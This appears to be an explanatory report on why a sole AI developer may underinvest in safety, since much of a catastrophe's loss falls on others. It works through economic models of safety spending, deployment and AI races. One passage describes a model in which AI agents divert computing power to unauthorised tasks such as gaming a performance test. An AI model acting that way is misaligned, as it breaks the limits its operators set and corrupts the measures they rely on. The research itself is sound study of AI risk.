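# The gap between what an AI catastrophe would cost a sole developer and what it would cost the world

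## Why a developer without rivals may still take too much risk

Advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, for example if people used it to design a virus deadlier than smallpox, or if a system more capable than its makers escaped their control. Nobody knows how likely this is. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk to humanity's existence was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A developer can lower the risk by testing for longer, paying for safety research, or leaving the most dangerous systems unbuilt. All of these cost money, so someone has to decide how much to do.

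Much of the worry about AI developers taking too much risk concerns rivalry. Companies and governments race, and each fears that caution will hand the lead to somebody less careful. A developer without rivals would not face that pressure, but it could still take more risk than the rest of the world would accept. It would bear the full burden of being careful, while much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people.

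### Harm that falls on others

Economists call such harm an externality, which is a harm or benefit that one party's activity brings to people who had no part in it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes may injure the car's buyer, who can complain, sue or choose another make next time, but they may also injure a pedestrian who never bought anything from Volkswagen. The carmaker's interest in future sales gives it a reason to prevent the buyer's injury. Unless a court or regulator steps in, it has a much weaker reason to prevent the pedestrian's, so it will tend to spend less on brakes than it would if it had to pay for both injuries.

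The same accounting applies to an AI catastrophe. The developer's *private loss* is everything it would lose, including the gains it would have had from success. *Global loss* is the sum of everyone's losses, including the developer's. The *external loss*, or harm to others, is global loss minus private loss, and the *share of the loss borne* by the developer is private loss divided by global loss. Global loss here covers only people alive at the time. Including people who would have been born later can make it much larger.

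*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a single firm that deploys AI and may suffer a security breach. The breach has probability *p*, costs the firm *L*, and costs outsiders *eL*. The firm's expected loss is *pL*, while the total expected loss is (1 + *e*)*pL*, so the firm bears a share of 1/(1 + *e*). If outsiders lose four times as much as the firm, that share is one fifth. In this model, the firm never deploys less AI than would be best for everyone, and it can deploy more. Breaches are ordinary commercial accidents, and *e* could be far larger in a catastrophe.

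To judge what is best for everyone, economists imagine a *planner*, a decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. The planner accepts some risk because a successful AI might help cure diseases, and delaying those cures is worthwhile only if it improves safety enough. The *remaining risk* is the probability of catastrophe that persists however much the planner spends on safety. A developer that counts only its private loss makes the same kind of trade-off, but with a smaller loss from catastrophe to weigh against the benefits.

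The *safety cost* is the money, time or capability that a developer gives up to lower the risk. AI researchers also call it the alignment tax. Askell and colleagues include the work of curating data, testing systems and studying their social effects. A speed limit on a self-driving car makes the car safer but less useful, and a company that refuses to build some kinds of facial recognition forgoes the revenue. Askell and colleagues also include the loss of a head start over competitors. A developer without rivals avoids only that loss and still bears the other costs.

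### Contest pressure and external loss

*Contest pressure* is the incentive to cut safety in order to beat a rival. Jones described it to Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side makes the sensible choice for itself and all end up worse off. Each laboratory reasons that the outcome will be the same even if it slows down, so it may as well stay in the race. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer without rivals, which would reduce the danger by slowing down.

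A developer without rivals may still take too much risk because some of the loss would fall on others. A monopoly carmaker would have the same weak reason to consider pedestrians' safety as one with competitors.

Competition and disregard for other people's losses both lead to too little safety, but either can occur without the other. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms every racer equally, so the risk cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy, and even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. A sole developer, by contrast, is under no pressure to hurry, and is less cautious than it should be only because it doesn't count the losses of others.

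Removing a developer's rivals eases competitive pressure, but it may also widen the gap between what the developer loses in a catastrophe and what everyone loses. Askell and colleagues expect that a company certain of finishing first would invest in safety only to the extent that regulators, liability law and the market reward it for doing so. They add in a note that a company able to keep later competitors out would probably lose some, though not all, of the market's reward for safety. The likely reason is that dissatisfied customers would have nowhere else to go.

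The argument so far assumes that the developer cares only about its own gains. Askell and colleagues adopt that assumption as a worst case but say they do not find it plausible, because people with consciences run companies and work in them. Conscience narrows the gap, but it is unclear how far anyone should rely on it when safety is expensive.

### What "sole" can mean

A *sole developer* is a firm, state or joint project that builds advanced AI and could slow down without being overtaken by a rival. No developer is in that position now. Several firms in more than one country are competing, and governments increasingly treat the technology as a strategic asset.

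A firm could end up without rivals by gaining a long lead. If progress came in a sudden leap, one company might hold systems that its competitors would need years to match. Askell and colleagues ask readers to imagine a company today whose tools for cyber attack and defence are more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. They also cite work on open-ended research races, which tend to end with the leader holding a monopoly, and note that the front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. A state could hold a monopoly by controlling the only project capable of the work. Several states could run a joint project and agree not to compete.

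A firm, a state and a joint project between states would each count different losses from a catastrophe. A firm would count mostly what its owners and staff would lose. A state that takes its duties seriously would count the deaths of its own citizens, and a joint project would count the deaths of every member's citizens. The more people a developer counts, the smaller the external loss, the part it ignores, from the same catastrophe. Knowing that a developer has no rivals therefore tells us very little about how much of the harm it would count.

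### Putting deaths in money

Comparing a firm's lost profits with lost lives requires a common unit. Governments face the same problem when they decide whether a safer road is worth its price, and they use the *value of a statistical life*. In a Federal Register notice (2026), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission bases its definition on how much an individual is willing to pay for a small reduction in the risk of death.

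Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* how analysts estimate the value of a statistical life. They ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of dying this year by a small amount, often 1 in 10,000, or they infer it from what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their risk by 1 in 10,000, they would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, which doesn't mean that anyone would agree to be killed for that amount.

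American agencies use figures of about that size and revise them over time. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) valued a statistical life at $9.1 million for 2012. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025. DOT's uncertainty range for 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled the value for children, to $26 million, but it withdrew the change in February 2026, saying the evidence was too thin.

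The dollar value placed on a life can change whether a country should pay for a safety measure alone. Shulman and Thornley consider a fall of 0.1 percentage points, over a decade, in the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, which by their estimate saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, and after a steep discount of 7% a year because the benefit arrives late, those lives are worth $646 billion. A measure that achieved the reduction for $1 trillion would therefore be too expensive for the United States alone, but worth buying for a coalition that split the bill. At DOT's current $14.2 million per life, the same calculation values the American lives alone at about $1.3 trillion, so the United States should pay for the measure by itself.

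The value placed on a life also changes the share of the loss that a firm bears. Suppose a catastrophe kills a million people and costs a company $1 trillion, with no other damage. At $7 million a life, the global loss is $8 trillion, including the company's own, and the company bears 12.5% of it. At $16.5 million a life, it bears less than 6%. For a state that counts only deaths, the value doesn't affect the share, provided that it is the same for every life. In practice it may differ, because willingness to pay rises with income and estimates vary greatly between countries. A rich state that applied its own figure at home and lower local figures abroad would seem to bear a larger share of the loss than its share of the deaths.

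Economists developed this method for small risks, and it is less suited to catastrophes. Jones applies $10 million a life to a 1% risk of death and concludes that avoiding the risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. That risk is a hundred times the increment commonly used in surveys. Shulman and Thornley's 0.1 percentage points is closer to the survey increment. In both cases, the estimates are more useful for showing orders of magnitude than for deciding close cases.

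### How much anyone has measured

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave an early explanation of why a company has less incentive for safety when the harm falls on people other than its customers. For example, a biased tool for predicting who will reoffend harms the accused, but the customer is a public authority. A major failure in a critical system could hurt a large part of society that has no dealings with the developer. They also explained why the company might never be held accountable. The harm may be too diffuse to attribute to anyone, exceed what the company and its insurer could pay, or fall on future generations, who cannot punish anybody. In a note, however, they add that a disaster is not wholly external if it also harms the company or its customers, though the company may still give it too little weight.

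The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists market failure among the obstacles to managing AI risk. It says market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the best level of risk reduction for society. Bengio and colleagues explain that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. For example, fake intimate imagery harms its victims but not the developer. Harm may also occur outside the country where a firm built the system. The report treats competition separately, as a further reason for cutting corners.

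Several leading developers have adopted safety measures voluntarily, but Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on whether these work in the long run. The first edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It based its argument on economic theory and on comparisons with industries such as tobacco. It also gave a reason for caution, since a company that releases a risky model may lose its users' trust, and over the long run that could matter more to it than a short-term gain.

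*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the plainest charge that AI firms take large private gains without bearing the full cost to society, but it does not measure the difference. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research given more or much more priority, and reads this as a sign of systemic underinvestment. Jones comes closest to a number. In most of the cases he models, the United States should spend at least 1% of its annual output on reducing AI's existential risk, even with no weight on future generations. That is more than $310 billion a year, which he told Gilson is far above current spending. In about a third of his simulations, however, the right amount is zero, because the risk is tiny or the spending would not reduce it.

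Jones calls this a selfish calculation, which could mislead. The selfish person in his model is a representative member of society who bears the whole loss, so the result is the amount a planner for the present population would spend. A selfish developer would not necessarily spend a similar amount.

The evidence of underspending is hard to apply to a sole developer because all of it comes from a market full of rivals, and both Jones and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attribute the underspending to rivalry. The data can't show how much of the shortfall would remain without rivals, because nobody has yet observed a sole developer of advanced AI. We therefore have to reason from what such a developer would lose and how that would affect its choice of safety. This requires asking how large the gap between private and global loss is, how it differs between a firm, a state and a coalition,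 which catastrophes widen it most, and whether anything offsets it, such as the developer's fear for itself or the benefits its success would bring to everyone else.

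## How much less safety the gap produces

A developer that counts only part of the loss will buy less safety than a planner would. How much less depends mostly on what an extra dollar spent on safety achieves.

### A developer choosing how much to spend

Suppose a sole developer can spend money on safety before it releases a system. If it spends nothing, the probability of catastrophe is *p*₀. Each further dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk is left, so after it spends *s* the probability is *p*₀ exp(−*ks*), where *k* measures how well the money works. If *k* is 0.05 per $1 billion, each billion cuts the risk by about 5%, and halving the risk costs about $14 billion. The developer counts a loss of *L* if the catastrophe happens. It chooses *s* to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

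*s* + *p*₀ exp(−*ks*) *L*

The first term is the safety cost and the second is the expected loss. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets up the same kind of problem for a company protecting its data. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to their model, gives the rule for solving it, which is to spend another $1 million as long as that reduces the expected loss by more than $1 million.

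Here, one more dollar of safety lowers the expected loss by *k* times its current size. The developer therefore stops when *kpL* = 1, where *p* is the probability it has reached. Rearranging gives the remaining risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe after the developer has spent what it chooses to spend:

*p* = 1/(*kL*)

The spending that gets it there is:

*s* = ln(*kp*₀*L*)/*k*

So the remaining risk is inversely proportional to the loss the developer counts. A developer that bears a tenth of the global loss leaves ten times as much risk as a planner would. Spending, by contrast, rises only with the logarithm of the loss. The starting risk *p*₀ does not appear in the first formula, so a developer with a more dangerous system spends more on safety but ends up at the same remaining risk.

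Some invented numbers show how far apart the two choices can be. Suppose the starting risk is 10%, *k* is 0.05 per $1 billion, and the developer's private loss is $1 trillion. The catastrophe kills all 8 billion people alive. At $1 million per person, the global loss is $8,000 trillion, or 8,000 times the developer's loss. This figure excludes people who would have been born later.

The developer spends about $32 billion on safety and leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe. The planner spends about $212 billion and leaves a risk of 0.00025%, which is 8,000 times smaller. Expected deaths are 160 million with the developer's spending and 20,000 with the planner's.

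The developer and the planner each stop spending on safety when the expected loss, as each counts it, is $20 billion. For the developer that is a 2% chance of losing $1 trillion, and for the planner it is a 0.00025% chance of losing $8,000 trillion. But as the planner counts it, the developer's 2% risk is an expected loss of $160 trillion, and another $180 billion spent on safety would have removed nearly all of it.

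A million dollars per life is far below the figures American agencies use. At $10 million, the planner would spend about $46 billion more and cut the remaining risk to a tenth. The value placed on a life therefore affects the remaining risk much more than the budget.

### What the returns to safety change

The factor of 8,000 depends on each billion dollars of safety spending removing the same fraction of the remaining risk. But each halving of the risk could easily cost more than the last. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is *p*₀/(1 + *s*), where *s* is safety spending in billions of dollars. The first billion halves the risk, the next halving costs $2 billion, and the one after that costs $4 billion.

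The developer now stops when 1 + *s* equals the square root of *p*₀*L*, which leaves a risk of √(*p*₀/*L*). The developer's risk is about 89 times the planner's instead of 8,000 times, because the ratio between their risks is now the square root of the ratio between their losses. The table gives both cases for several sizes of counted loss, again with a starting risk of 10%.

| Loss counted | Spending, if each billion removes the same fraction | Remaining risk | Spending, if each halving costs twice the last | Remaining risk |
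|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 trillion | $0 | 10% | $2 billion | 3.2% |
| $1 trillion | $32 billion | 2% | $9 billion | 1% |
| $10 trillion | $78 billion | 0.2% | $31 billion | 0.32% |
| $100 trillion | $124 billion | 0.02% | $99 billion | 0.1% |
| $8,000 trillion | $212 billion | 0.00025% | $893 billion | 0.011% |

Safety budgets are a poor guide to danger, and comparing them with the planner's would make the wrong developer look more dangerous. In the first case, the developer spends about 15% of what the planner would and leaves 8,000 times the risk the planner would leave. In the second, it spends only 1% as much as the planner but leaves 89 times the risk.

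Other curves give different ratios. The worked example in *Investing in Cybersecurity* divides the chance of a breach by 1 + *s*, by its square or by its cube, depending on how vulnerable the data are. For losses 8,000 times apart, these curves give risks about 89, 400 and 850 times apart. Steeper curves give ratios closer to 8,000.

Nobody knows which curve describes AI safety. Jones assumes that each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk that money can remove. David Tan makes a similar assumption about research time in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Neither assumption rests on data about safety research. Testing for a known kind of fault might follow this pattern, since each round could catch a similar share of the remaining faults. Research on problems that nobody yet understands could take much longer to reduce risk.

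Some of the risk may also be impossible to remove. In Jones's baseline, spending can remove only half of it. If the same were true of the worked example, 5 percentage points of the 10% would remain whatever anyone did. The developer would end at 7% and the planner at just over 5%, so the ratio between their risks would fall from 8,000 to 1.4. But the difference would still be 2 percentage points, which would cost the world $160 trillion in expectation. The ratio is useful for showing how the mechanism works, but the absolute difference determines how many more people would be expected to die.

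Real safety measures also often come in discrete steps. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge this for security technology and treat their smooth curve as a first approximation. Suppose the only measure available is a single testing programme that cuts the risk from 10% to 1%. For a developer with $1 trillion at stake, the programme saves $90 billion in expectation. If it costs $50 billion, the developer buys it, as the planner would, so the external loss doesn't reduce safety, however large it is. If it costs $100 billion, the developer buys nothing and leaves the risk at 10%, ten times the planner's level.

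### When the developer buys no safety

When *kp*₀*L* is less than 1, even the first dollar spent on safety reduces the developer's expected loss by less than a dollar. The formula for spending then gives a negative number, so the developer spends nothing. In the worked example, the cut-off is a private loss of $200 billion, so a developer with $100 billion at stake would release the system at the full 10% risk.

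Weak safety methods have the same effect. If *k* were a tenth as large, the developer with $1 trillion at stake would also spend nothing, while the planner would spend about $1.7 trillion to reduce the risk to 0.0025%. Within some range, making safety more difficult leads the planner to spend more and the developer to stop spending.

Gordon and Loeb find something similar within a single company. Under some assumptions about how well security spending works, the company should spend little or nothing on its most vulnerable data, because they are too expensive to protect, and concentrate on moderately vulnerable data instead.

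They also find that, for two broad classes of curve, a company that cares only about expected costs should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss it faces. The limit applies to the first curve above. With a 10% risk to $1 trillion, the developer's expected loss is $100 billion, so it will never spend more than about $37 billion, however good or bad safety research is. Better research would lower the remaining risk, but it could not bring the developer's budget anywhere near the planner's $212 billion. *Investing in Cybersecurity* cites later work that extends the limit to many more curves and other work that finds exceptions.

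Jones's model uses parameters chosen for AI, so it can show how counting only part of the loss changes spending on safety. In his baseline the risk is 1%, and society should spend 15.8% of its output each year for a decade to reduce it. He reports that if a life is worth half as much, spending falls to 8.3% of output and the remaining risk rises from 0.67% to 0.78%. The arithmetic is the same for a decision-maker who pays for all the safety but counts half of the loss. Solving his equation for smaller shares shows that spending stops altogether when the decision-maker counts a little under a quarter of the loss, and a firm might well bear less than that.

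All these calculations treat a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to losing the average amount for certain. Gordon and Loeb warn that this is unrealistic for catastrophes, which decision-makers would pay more than the average to avoid, and they exclude such losses from their model. The formulas above still work if *L* includes an allowance for that aversion. But the planner's allowance could be larger or smaller than the developer's, and a difference would change the share of the loss that the developer effectively counts.

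### Deploying or waiting

Tan also models a developer's decision whether to release the system. A successful system is worth *V* to whoever deploys it. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each party loses *D*. Tan built the model to study a race, but he also works out when deployment is worthwhile for a single actor that considers only its own gains and losses. He expects a leader to return to that calculation if it can be confident that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time.

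The lone actor's expected gain is π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. If it keeps the whole prize, it deploys when:

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π

A planner for two parties counts the loss twice, so 2*D* replaces *D*. With π = 0.9, *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the lone actor deploys once the system is worth more than 12.2, and the planner waits until it is worth more than 23.3. If the system is worth 15, the lone actor expects to gain 2.5 by deploying it, while the two parties together expect to lose 7.5.

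Tan concludes that an actor can take full account of its own ruin and still deploy too early for society. He leaves races with more than two parties, and parties with unequal losses, to later research, but the planner's sum extends to *N* parties that would each lose *D*. The threshold is then [*I* + *N*(1 − π)*D*]/π. With the same numbers, it is about 112 for ten parties and 1,112 for a hundred. The lone actor's threshold stays at 12.2 because that actor doesn't consider how many others would be ruined.

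The same inequality also gives the highest acceptable risk for a system of a given value. If the system is worth 50, a lone actor will deploy it at any risk below 33%. A planner for two parties would accept up to 20%, a planner for ten 4.7%, and a planner for a hundred 0.5%. Once there are many parties, the acceptable risk is roughly inversely proportional to their number. This result requires no assumption about the returns to safety, because the only decision is whether to deploy at a given level of risk.

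*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the whole economy, assuming that transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year and discounting the future at 3% a year. Even with growth that high, a planner would develop the technology only if its one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28%. The developer in the worked example stopped at 2%, about seven times higher.

Tan's thresholds show whether deploying now is better than never deploying, but he leaves the question of when it is best to deploy to later work. For a sole developer, that question is more pressing, since nobody is forcing it to hurry. Tan assumes that each year of safety research cuts the chance of disaster by a constant fraction, which makes it possible to work out an answer.

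Suppose the risk starts at 100% and halves every year, and each year of research costs 1. Waiting is then another form of safety spending. In a catastrophe, the developer would lose the prize, *V*, and suffer damage, *D*, for a total loss of *V* + *D*. With *V* = 50 and *D* = 100, it waits 6.7 years and deploys at a risk of about 1%. A planner acting for a hundred parties, each of which would suffer *D* but only one of which would win the prize, waits 12.8 years and deploys at a risk of about 0.014%.

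The developer is one of a hundred parties, but its risk is 67 times the planner's rather than 100 times. The ratio is lower because the developer would also lose the prize in a catastrophe, and it counts that loss in full. A large prize therefore gives a sole developer a reason to be careful as well as to deploy.

Sometimes the planner would never deploy a system that the developer would. If each year of research cost 5 instead of 1, the developer would wait 4.4 years and then deploy. The planner would never deploy, because by the time the system was safe enough, the research would have cost more than the system was worth.

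### Deploying too widely

A firm can usually limit how widely it deploys AI, for example by giving a system access to one database instead of all of them. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Sukwoong Choi models a firm under no competitive pressure that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. Wider deployment earns more, with diminishing returns, but it also gives attackers more ways in and makes a successful attack more damaging.

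In this model, the chance of a breach is deployment divided by the sum of deployment and defence. If λθ is 1 or less, where λ is the severity of a breach and θ is the capability of the AI, the firm spends nothing on defence. Above 1, the firm increases defence in proportion to deployment, so the chance of a breach stays at 1/√(λθ). More capable systems do more damage because firms give them wider access than their controls can safely handle.

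If outsiders again lose *e* dollars for each dollar the firm loses, the planner solves the firm's problem with (1 + *e*)λ in place of λ. The planner then chooses a breach probability lower than the firm's by a factor of √(1 + *e*), as in the second curve above. When outsiders lose four times as much as the firm, the firm accepts about 2.2 times the breach risk that the planner would.

Choi illustrates the firm's excess deployment with four industries, using a deployment index that would equal 4 in every industry if breaches did no harm. The table compares the firm's choice with two benchmarks. The first, calculated from Choi's formula, is the best outcome when a planner controls both deployment and defence. The second is the best outcome a regulator can achieve by controlling deployment alone.

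| Industry | Outsiders' loss per $1 lost by the firm | Firm's choice | Planner controls both | Regulator controls deployment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $0.30 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | $0.50 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | $1.00 | 1.84 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | $1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The regulator has to cut deployment further than the planner would because the firm still does too little to defend whatever it deploys. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate how much AI anyone uses. Choi based the severity of breaches on IBM's average breach cost for each industry but assumed the losses to outsiders.

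In Choi's model, relatively small external losses can reduce the right amount of deployment to zero. In healthcare, it is already zero when outsiders lose one and a half times as much as the firm. In retail, the mildest case, it reaches zero when they lose about 3.4 times as much. Taken literally, the model implies that a planner should switch the AI off when facing a catastrophe, in which others lose thousands of times more than the firm. Such small losses are enough partly because the firm collects all the benefits of deployment in the model.

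Better AI can also push the firm and the planner in opposite directions. When breaches are severe, each improvement in capability at first adds more to the damage than to the earnings, so it makes sense to deploy less until capability reaches a turning point where the earnings catch up. The planner's turning point comes later than the firm's because the planner counts outsiders' losses. With Choi's figures for financial services, capability has passed the firm's turning point but not the planner's, so the firm responds to a better system by deploying it more widely, while the planner would cut back. The firm's excess deployment therefore grows, even though an outside observer would see a firm sensibly adopting better technology.

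Choi's firm never deploys too little, but *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows that a whole economy can. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models many small firms whose AI agents divert some computing power from useful work to unauthorised tasks, such as gaming a performance test. The more computing power they divert in total, the more likely a loss that hits every firm becomes. Investors account for their own exposure to that loss but take its probability as given, since no small firm can change it. In an economy with a single industry, they build too much AI capacity under conditions that Pinter sets out.

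The result can reverse with two industries. In Pinter's example, one makes software, the other makes devices, and buyers need both. More AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work in software then pays better, so the AI agents there divert less, and total diversion can fall. A planner would want more AI capacity in devices than the market provides.

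Unlike Pinter's investors, a sole developer knows that its own choices affect the probability of disaster. It may also be large enough to affect wages, which could lead to more safety or less. In one extension, Pinter lets a single AI controller direct the agents of many firms. The controller takes into account that diversion makes the common loss more likely, which is a reason to divert less, but also that diversion lowers the wages its firms pay, which is a reason to divert more. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore increase or reduce diversion.

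## What remains when competitors are removed from race models

An AI catastrophe could ruin the developer that caused it and kill its owners and staff. One objection to the argument so far is therefore that developers may take too much risk only because rivals push them, and that a developer without rivals would be as careful as the rest of the world needs it to be. Economists' models of AI races can test this. Most of them assume at least two competitors, but removing all but one shows how much risk remains and why.

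### When caution costs nothing

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) gives the objection its best support. In its model, each player decides how much its AI may do independently. An AI with more freedom does better in the contest between the players. But freedom beyond some point, which nobody knows in advance, causes a catastrophe that destroys every player. The probability of catastrophe, *F*, depends only on how much freedom the freest AI has.

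If the loss from catastrophe is 1 and the prize for winning is *v*, each player expects:

(1 − *F*) × (chance of winning) × *v* − *F*

A player's chance of winning is its AI's freedom, raised to the power α, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all players. The larger α is, the more a small advantage in freedom improves a player's chance of winning.

Such a contest can make players accept large risks for small prizes. Suppose the risk rises in proportion to freedom, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss, and α is 30. By Polborn's formula, two players then run a 42% risk of catastrophe even in the safest outcome that neither has a reason to leave. Ten players run a 21% risk, because a little extra freedom is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals. Pollution, by contrast, usually gets worse with more polluters, since each suffers a smaller share of the damage it does.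 Polborn writes that "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die", so adding players to the model does not reduce what each loses in a catastrophe.

Polborn writes that a single developer would choose a safer level, although his equations assume at least two players. Setting the number of players to one shows how much safer. The sole player is certain to win, so it expects:

(1 − *F*)*v* − *F* = *v* − (1 + *v*)*F*

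Freedom now affects the developer's payoff only through *F*, which lowers that payoff. The developer therefore allows only as much freedom as is completely safe, however large the prize. Removing the rival cuts the risk from 42% to zero, even if the developer cares only about itself.

The result depends on Polborn's explicit assumption that restraint is "directly costless". The prize is worth the same whether the AI is free or tightly restricted, so freeing it is useful only for beating a competitor. An early race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman has the same feature, since the only drawback of safety for a team is a lower chance of finishing first. Polborn also discusses players who must pay to develop the dangerous technology, which gives them another reason to hold back, but he doesn't discuss players who must pay for safety.

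Even without rivals, a real developer would earn less by restricting what its AI may do alone. Suppose that risk and prize both grow in proportion to the AI's freedom, and that full freedom carries a 50% risk and a prize as large as the loss. A sole developer would then allow half of full freedom and accept a 25% risk. If one outsider stood to lose as much as the developer and gain nothing from success, a planner counting both would allow no freedom at all. The sole developer therefore takes risks again once caution reduces its earnings, and takes more than the planner would.

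### Whether to build at all

Polborn's developer chooses how far to loosen its system. David Tan's developer, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, chooses whether to deploy one, and the model makes it easy to see why a rival matters so much. Tan compares what a developer expects from deploying first with what it expects if the rival deploys first. When the winner takes the whole prize, the two payoffs are:

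Deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Rival deploying first: −(1 − π)*D*

As before, π is the chance that the system is safe, *V* its value, *D* each party's loss in a catastrophe and *I* the cost of deployment. The expected loss is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the developer deploys once π*V* exceeds *I*. With the earlier figures of π = 0.9, *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, it deploys once the system is worth 1.1.

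Without a rival, if the developer doesn't deploy, nobody does and no catastrophe happens. The threshold is then the lone actor's 12.2, which rises with *D*. Tan derives the same formula for a nuclear first strike, because a country that doesn't strike survives. The objection is therefore right to the extent that a sole developer's fear for itself restrains it, a fear that competition had made irrelevant.

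Competition can even give a developer that fears catastrophe a reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 85%. If *D* is 100, deploying first cuts its expected loss from 15 to 10, and that reduction exceeds the cost of deployment. It would therefore deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from going first. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium, and it disappears when there is no rival.

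How much risk the developer's fear for itself still allows depends on what it hopes to gain. If deployment costs almost nothing, a sole developer goes ahead whenever the risk is below:

*W*/(*W* + *D*)

Here *W* is the developer's gain from success. If catastrophe is nine times as bad for the developer as success is good, the limit is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. The same limit determines whether two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would build at a risk below the limit even if the other paused. At a higher risk, neither wants to build if the other has stopped, so they could keep an agreement to pause if each could check on the other.

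Both *W* and *D* measure only the builder's own stakes. A leader who hoped that AI would prevent his own death from old age might want success as much as he feared catastrophe, and he would then accept any risk below 50%. The highest risk a planner would accept would again be lower, roughly in proportion to the number of people who shared the catastrophe.

Polborn recounts that some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared it might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not proceed if the chance were more than about three in a million. By the formula above, that limit implies a loss some 333,000 times as large as the gain from having the bomb. Fear of his own death could hardly produce such a ratio. The limit makes more sense if Compton was counting the loss to everyone, and he had spoken of "drawing the final curtain on mankind".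 Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely, and notes that an early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the calculated force.

### A firm that keeps scaling

Developers usually improve a technology step by step. They can stop at any point and keep selling what they have. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position. Each step forward raises a firm's profits but may trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. Stopping removes any further risk.

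A firm on its own will take a step that would raise all its future profits by 3% and has a 2% chance of ending them. It stops when the chance of disaster is as large as the percentage growth in profits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two competing firms never stop earlier than a monopolist, their term for a firm whose rival has made no progress.

One of their examples separates the effect of competition from the technology's own value. A firm's profit depends on a prize that grows with its technology and on the share it wins by being ahead. With their illustrative figures, a sole developer that always kept the whole prize would stop once its total risk reached 22%, while two firms competing for shares could continue until the total risk reached 78%. Competition accounts for most of the danger in this case, but a sole developer that counts only its own losses still accepts more than a one-in-five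 chance of disaster.

In another example, two firms sell the same product and better technology cuts their costs. The monopolist runs a total risk of 22.5%, compared with at most 25.5% for two competing firms. But this monopolist still has a rival, which never advanced but continues to sell, and it advances partly to take that rival's customers. With the same demand and costs, a firm that had the market to itself would take no risk. If each step were half as dangerous, that firm would advance and accept a total risk of 14%. A leader whose competitors have fallen behind may therefore take more risk than one with no competitors.

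In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their profits in a disaster. In the example with the prize, a planner who saw no benefits beyond the firm's profits would not take the first step if outsiders would lose even half as much as the firm.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model by the same two economists, in which firms can slow down instead of stopping for good. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster is possible only while AI is ahead of it. Two firms could keep pace with safety research forever and run no risk, but if the risk from going faster is low, both earn more when both race. In one simple version, the risk per month stays constant as long as AI is ahead of safety research, so racing forever makes disaster certain eventually. The firms still prefer racing when the disaster is likely to come late, because they discount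 distant profits.

A single owner of both firms, choosing between these two courses, would also race. Ending the rivalry would not help, because racing is already best for the two firms together. Fudenberg and Koh observe in a note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they counted any of society's losses as their own.

### When safety takes time

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms also have to give something up for safety, because they divide limited resources between reaching AGI quickly and making it safe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk that AGI, once built, ends in disaster. If there are enough firms, they race even though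 they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The loss cancels out in Tan's race for the same reason.

In Polborn's earlier model, ten players take less risk than two, while in the newer model, which he co-wrote, firms take more risk when there are more of them. This disagreement is about crowded markets, so it matters less for a sole developer. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. They also find that when there are few firms, giving each one more resources can reduce the risk, because the firms spend some of those resources on safety.

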